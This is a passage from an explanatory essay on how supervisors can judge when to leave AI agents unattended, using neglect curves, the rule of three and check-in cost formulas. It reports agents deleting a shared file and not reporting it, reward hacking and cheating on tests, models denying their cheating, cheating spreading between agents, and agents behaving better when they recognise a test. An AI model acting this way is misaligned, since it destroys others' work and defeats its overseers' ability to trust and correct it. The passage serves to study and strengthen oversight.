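Arithmetic by small models is very different from the work of a current agent, but the result is a reason not to assume that an agent that reliably finishes one-hour tasks will do equally well in the first hour of a ten-hour task. Zhao recommends that tests record whether each attempt is still correct at fixed checkpoints. These records would also show when the work goes wrong, which is needed to plot a neglect curve and can't be learned from a pass or fail at the end.

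### Running time, human time and actions

METR states that a time horizon is not the length of time an agent can act by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they write code faster and take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go where a person would build it in stages. METR does not publish running times because they vary greatly with the agent's setup and the company that runs the model.

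For example, an agent that worked five times as fast as a person would finish a 27-hour task in 5.4 hours, an 8.7-hour task in about an hour and three quarters, and the 23-minute task from the half-life model in less than 5 minutes. To compare the turn lengths in Claude Code's logs with a time horizon, we therefore need to know how fast the agent works.

Running time can even rank two agents backwards. Agent A takes an hour to do a task that would take a person 4 hours. Agent B does the same task in 15 minutes with half as many actions, and can also do a task twice as long. These are the longest tasks that each can do acceptably without help:

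| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Human time for the task | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| Actions | 120 | 120 |
| Running time | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |

Agent A seems twice as autonomous as agent B when measured by unattended running time. The two are equal by number of actions, and agent B is ahead by human time. Agent B is clearly the more capable of the two.

Fan-out has the same problem. If each task takes the supervisor 10 minutes to brief and check, the basic formula gives a fan-out of 7 for agent A and 4 for agent B. But a supervisor who is always busy gets through six tasks an hour with either agent, and those tasks would take a human 24 hours for A and 48 for B. Olsen and Wood's faster robots likewise lowered fan-out while their teams covered as much ground or more. Agent B would lose its advantage if its larger results took longer to check and raised the supervisor's time per task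 from 10 minutes to 20.

An agent can also run for a long time on work that is not difficult. METR does not count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people or agents could solve them separately at the same time. An agent that works through such a list may run all weekend without having a long time horizon. A stuck agent may also keep running until it reaches a limit.

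Running time still matters because it is how long the supervisor has for other work, which is an hour with agent A and half an hour with agent B. The number of actions matters for safety, since any action might delete a file or send a message to the wrong person. Agent B takes four actions a minute and agent A takes two, so if the supervisor is away for ten minutes, agent B takes 40 unchecked actions and agent A takes 20.

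## Whether unattended performance is evidence for trust

For a supervisor deciding when to come back, trusting a machine means expecting its work to stay above the performance threshold for a certain length of time. The most direct evidence is how well the machine performed when left alone before. How much that evidence proves depends on how many times it worked alone, how carefully someone checked the results, and how much damage a single failure could do.

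### The case for relying on a record

A supervisor can measure neglect tolerance without defining autonomy or knowing how the machine works. The supervisor picks a threshold, leaves the machine alone, then judges its work. Anyone who thinks the threshold was too low can judge the same work against a higher one. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, call neglect tolerance a key metric for autonomy. In their framework, a vehicle is not autonomous enough for practical use if its effectiveness under neglect falls below a threshold.

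Each period the agent works unattended also adds an observation of how it performs on the supervisor's own tasks, which the agent's developer usually can't test. Any run could disprove the claim that the agent works acceptably for an hour, so repeated successes give the supervisor some reason to believe it. The supervisor can also lengthen the periods gradually, trying twenty minutes after many good periods of ten, much as managers extend trust to new staff.

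The other grounds for trust are weaker. An agent's confident tone is poor evidence, and a published test score comes from somebody else's tasks.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails on 1% of its runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through 300 runs without a failure is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, which is about 4.9%. An agent that failed more often would be even less likely to manage it. So if a supervisor sees 300 clean runs, they can put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. Statisticians call the general version the **rule of three**:

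upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 / number of clean runs

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. By the same rule, 30 clean runs give a limit of about 10%, and 3,000 give 0.1%. If one run fails, the supervisor needs 473 runs with no other failure among them to get back to a limit of 1%.

The rule applies only if the next run has the same agent, tools, permissions and mix of tasks as the earlier ones. Strictly speaking, an agent's record starts over when its developer replaces the underlying model.

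The runs also have to be independent, and repeated attempts at the same task usually are not, as METR's tests showed. If 300 runs without a failure consist of six attempts at each of 50 tasks, the evidence is closer to that from 50 independent runs, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 6%.

Someone also has to check every run well enough to notice a failure. If reviewers catch half of all failures, 300 runs with no detected failures show only that the true failure rate is below 2%. If reviewers missed as large a share of failures as Anthropic's paid testers did, the limit would be over 7%.

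Finally, the supervisor has to decide in advance which runs count. If an agent fails on average once in 100 runs, about one in twenty of its failures will be followed by at least 300 clean runs. A supervisor who starts counting after the last failure and reports the result once the streak is long enough can eventually get a clean record from a mediocre agent.

### From a failure rate to a check-in interval

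A supervisor deciding when to check needs the failure rate per hour rather than per run. If each of 300 clean runs lasted two hours, the agent worked for 600 hours without a failure, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/600, or 0.005 failures an hour.

The interval has to balance needless checks against late ones. Let c be the cost of one check, r the number of failures per hour, L the loss for each hour that a failure goes undetected, and T the time between checks. Checks then cost c/T per hour of running. A failure is equally likely to happen at any point between two checks, so on average it goes undetected for half the interval, and failures cost r × L × T/2 per hour. The total is:

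cost per hour = c/T + rLT/2

The first part falls as T grows and the second rises. The total is lowest where the two are equal:

T = √(2c / (rL))

Suppose a check takes six minutes of the supervisor's time (c = 0.1 hours), the agent fails once every 20 hours (r = 0.05), and each hour a failure goes undetected takes an hour to fix (L = 1). Then rL is 0.05 and the best interval between checks is √(0.2/0.05), or 2 hours. The next table compares this case with two others.

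| Case | c (hours) | rL | Best interval | Cost for each hour of running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 hours | 6 minutes |
| Losses 100 times greater | 0.1 | 5 | 12 minutes | 1 hour |
| Checks take half an hour | 0.5 | 0.05 | 4.5 hours | 13 minutes |

When losses are 100 times greater, the best interval between checks is only ten times shorter, because it varies with the inverse square root of the loss. Even at that interval, the supervisor loses an hour for every hour the agent runs, half to checking and half to expected damage. The agent is worth running only if it does more than an hour's worth of work in that time.

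Half an hour is a realistic time for checking an agent's work in detail. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* describes five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about where US presidents were born. Their 7,230-word log would take about half an hour to read. The best interval between checks is longer for an agent that is harder to check, so a long interval does not always mean that the agent is reliable. The figure in the last column is a better guide, because it rises with both the failure rate and the difficulty of checking.

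The supervisor doesn't need to know the failure rate exactly. A supervisor who puts it at a quarter of its true value will wait twice as long as they should, but the total cost will be only 25% higher than the minimum.

The formula depends on a constant failure rate, as the half-life model does. With a limit of 0.005 failures an hour and the other values for ordinary work, it gives a best interval of 6.3 hours. But that limit came from two-hour runs, so nobody has seen what the agent does in its third hour. The supervisor would need to try longer runs before waiting that long.

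### Harm that is complete before anyone checks

In the formula, damage builds up until someone notices, but some failures do all their damage at once. One test in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of model behavior kept by the AI safety company Gray Swan, involved storage shared by several teams. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that an agent told to free up space there deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

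If failures like this happen q times an hour and each does damage D, they add a third part to the cost:

cost per hour = c/T + rLT/2 + qD

The new part does not contain T, so checking more often doesn't reduce it. Suppose an agent destroys something once every 1,000 hours and replacing it takes 200 hours. That adds an average of 12 minutes of replacement work to each hour of running, whether the supervisor checks every two hours or every two minutes. This is twice as much time as everything else takes in the ordinary case.

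A check may still help if the agent shows signs of trouble first, or would go on to delete more files. Otherwise, the supervisor has to act before the run. Passi and Singh call this steering, and their examples include limiting which folders and outside services the agent can reach and requiring approval for consequential actions. Approval works best for a few rare actions, since people stop reading frequent requests. Backups make the damage reversible. If a backup cuts the repair from 200 hours to one, the expected repair time falls from 12 minutes to about 4 seconds.

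### Rare disasters in a good average

Average performance can look good even when a few runs account for most of the expected damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is a collection of 3,607 incidents that users of AI agents reported in public posts. An AI classifier rated 40.7% of them as negligible, 38.1% as minor, 17.1% as significant and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The reports are unverified, and people probably post more readily about dramatic failures. The collection also doesn't count successful runs, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

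Its proportions still show how much the severe cases could matter. Suppose a minor incident leads to a loss of half an hour, a significant one 5 hours and a severe one 500 hours. These figures are invented, but under them the severe 3.4% account for 94% of the total loss. A neglect curve that averages performance over all runs would barely reflect the severe cases.

The supervisor can deal with part of this problem by recording severe failures separately and setting a stricter limit for them. By the rule of three, to show that severe failures occur in fewer than one run in 10,000, someone has to check about 30,000 runs and find none. A large company might do that in a few weeks, but a single developer never will, and pooling the records of many developers mixes different tasks and permissions.

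A clean record of practical length is not enough evidence to trust an agent that could cause very serious harm. After 300 clean runs, the upper limit on the rate of severe failures is 1%, the same as for failures of any kind. That limit might be acceptable if the worst outcome is an afternoon of wasted work, but it is too high if the agent could lose a customer database.

### Errors that look like progress

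Passi and Singh describe a less obvious version of the robot in the dead end, from a computational biology laboratory that was testing AI agents. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speeds and then averaging across the group. Instead, it used one fly's data for the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the allowed range and the agent passed. The researchers found the mistake only when they went through the agent's steps. They called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

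The agent might have done badly with other flies. Someone who checked only answers would have added a clean run to its record.

Other agents cheat by satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent, which researchers call reward hacking. Gray Swan tested 20 models for this, and Faisal reports that the rate ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The choice of model can therefore greatly affect how closely someone needs to supervise an agent.

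Each result is an average over 25 scenarios, which again can hide a problem concentrated in a few of them. An agent that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%. The estimates are also rough. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1% has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Even an agent that cheated at a steady rate of 0.8% would have only about a 9% chance of completing 300 runs without cheating.

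Cheating can considerably inflate an agent's record. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that 22 models passed cybersecurity tasks 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% once the researchers removed the passes that involved cheating. Asking an agent what it did is not a reliable way to detect cheating. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that all five models it had tested for cheating on such tasks had cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that cheating could mislead users when success is hard to verify.

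One reply is that supervisors can measure how good their checks are. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that people and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting reward hacking. Efroni builds loopholes into the tasks in advance so that software can automatically detect whether an agent has used one. A supervisor could similarly plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many the reviewers find. That gives the catch rate needed to correct the rule of three.

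The check-in interval also needs correcting. If each check has an independent 50% chance of catching a failure, a failure lasts one and a half intervals on average instead of half an interval. In the ordinary case, this shortens the best interval from 2 hours to about 70 minutes. But if the reviewer would miss an error every time, as anyone who looked only at the answer would with the fruit-fly result, the supervisor needs a different kind of check, because more checks of the same kind won't catch it.

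For another task in the same laboratory, the lead researcher could check the work quickly by plotting the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. The two lines should move in opposite directions when the fly walks, so a glance at the plot was enough to catch some serious mistakes. It would miss others, though. If the agent confused two programming languages that number video frames differently, every label would be one frame off, but the plot would still look plausible.

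Passi and Singh argue that an agent that works correctly most of the time can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent. A growing record of clean runs could therefore reflect fewer failures or less attentive checking. Planted errors would help here too, because if a supervisor catches a smaller share of them over time, recent clean runs are weaker evidence than earlier ones.

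### New tasks and new teammates

A record on one kind of work is weak evidence about performance on another. A coding agent with 300 clean runs fixing small bugs has no record of moving a company's data to a new system. It may do well, but the rule of three can't bound its failure rate on the new task, because that task did not come from the same mix of tasks as the 300 runs.

An agent's behavior on the same task can also change with what it has seen other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% cheated when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. On a new problem, with no record of anyone else's attempts in view, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated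 again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

A clean record from working alone would therefore have been a very poor guide to how these agents behaved in a team. Failures in a team also tend to cluster. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A hundred clean runs by agents that share messages therefore can't be counted as a hundred independent runs, and a supervisor who plans for one failure at a time may face dozens at once. Catching the first cheat may not be enough, because 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw.

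This objection limits how much an old record can show, but a supervisor can still build a new one. A cautious supervisor can start with frequent checks and use the rule-of-three limit in place of the unknown failure rate in the interval formula. With the same costs as in the ordinary case, 10 hours of the new work without a failure would give an interval of 49 minutes, and 100 hours would give 2.6 hours, provided that the agent had already done some runs that long. The interval grows with the square root of the record's length, so ten times as much experience justifies waiting about three times as long.

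A supervisor using this method will check a very reliable agent more often than necessary. The extra checking is reasonable on unfamiliar work, at least where failures are reversible. Initial hours without a failure offer no protection against an irreversible one later.

### Agents that recognize a test

Leading AI models can often tell when someone is evaluating them. If an agent behaves better when it recognizes a test, its clean runs are evidence only about situations that look like tests. An agent might do this without scheming, just by responding to cues, such as an artificial-looking task or a mention of grading, that are missing from ordinary work.

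Suppose an agent never fails when it recognizes a test and fails on 10% of ordinary runs. It could pass 300 or 3,000 tests that it recognizes, and the results would not reflect the 10% failure rate. More tests of the same kind would only make the supervisor more confident in a failure estimate that is too low.

A supervisor can base an agent's track record on ordinary work by checking a random sample of its runs without warning. This takes a lot of checking, because only the checked runs count as evidence. If an agent completes 300 ordinary runs and the supervisor closely examines 30 and finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 10%. Lowering the limit to 1% would require checking all 300 and finding no failures.

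Random checks help catch an agent that behaves well only when it knows someone is watching. They are less effective against an agent that behaves differently when the stakes are high, because high-stakes runs may be too rare to appear in the sample. The supervisor could simulate high-stakes runs, but the agent might recognize the simulation. Limits on what the agent can do are a safer basis for leaving it alone in those cases than any number of good runs, since they still work if the agent's behavior changes.

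### Whether neglect tolerance measures autonomy

Even a perfect record of unattended work might not measure autonomy. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz's *Autonomy Reconsidered* distinguishes how much a machine can do from how little it relies on others, two attributes that people often combine under the word "autonomy".

They begin with every course of events that a robot's program could produce within a time limit, which they call its behavior potential. Those that reach the goal make up its success potential. The size of the success potential measures the robot's capability, and a ratio measures how far it can do without help:

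fulfillment = size of success potential / size of behavior potential

A thermostat that only has to keep a room cool has a fulfillment of 1, given enough time and a powerful enough air conditioner. It always succeeds and never needs help, but it can do very little. It can also run unattended for years, far longer than any coding agent. By this division, neglect time mainly measures non-reliance, and people who treat it as a measure of capability will overrate simple machines with easy jobs.

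Fulfillment also depends on the conditions, as neglect time does. In a simulation, a robot had to cross a grid with obstacles. When it moved in the direction it intended only 40% of the time and had 40 steps, it reached the goal in none of 50 runs. When it moved as intended 90% of the time, had 60 steps and gave more weight to distant rewards in its planning, it succeeded in all 50. (By the rule of three, 50 successes out of 50 still leave room for a failure rate of almost 6%.)

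Goodrich and colleagues assign one robot a higher level of autonomy than another only if it succeeds in every case where the other does and in some additional cases. They compared three programs over 50 trials in a difficult version of the grid. One program succeeded far more often than another but failed in a trial where the other reached the goal, so neither had a higher level of autonomy. Comparing neglect times, by contrast, always ranks one machine above the other unless the times are equal. Someone choosing an agent by neglect time alone could miss that the lower-ranked one can do a job the other can't.

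A robot can also get better results by being less independent. In their account, a person's help can increase a robot's success potential but reduces what the person can do elsewhere. Whether a robot should ask for help more often depends on whether that increase is worth more than the work the person gives up.

Talamadupula, Srivastava and Kephart (2017), in *Workflow Complexity for Collaborative Interactions*, also caution that high neglect tolerance is not good in itself. They rated it as high, medium or low for several kinds of joint work, including booking travel, scheduling meetings and planning medical treatment. Medical professionals may want a less independent agent. A doctor who has to approve each step of a treatment plan gains little from software that can work alone for an hour, and might prefer software that explains each step well.

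Other researchers measure autonomy without timing anything. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. These levels measure how much authority an agent has been given. Designers can choose that separately from how capable the agent is, so even a poor agent can have an observer who never steps in. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon and colleagues (2025) inspect the code that connects a model to its tools to see what effects the agent's actions can have and how it can be overseen. This avoids the risks of running the agent, but it can't show how often the agent will fail.

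In the check-in calculation, a record of unattended work provides an estimate of the failure rate, and the time people spend reviewing measures the effort a check takes. The possible damage depends mostly on permissions, which someone can read from the agent's settings and code before the first run. If an owner removes an agent's permission to delete files, the agent's neglect time might not change, but leaving it alone for that time becomes much safer.
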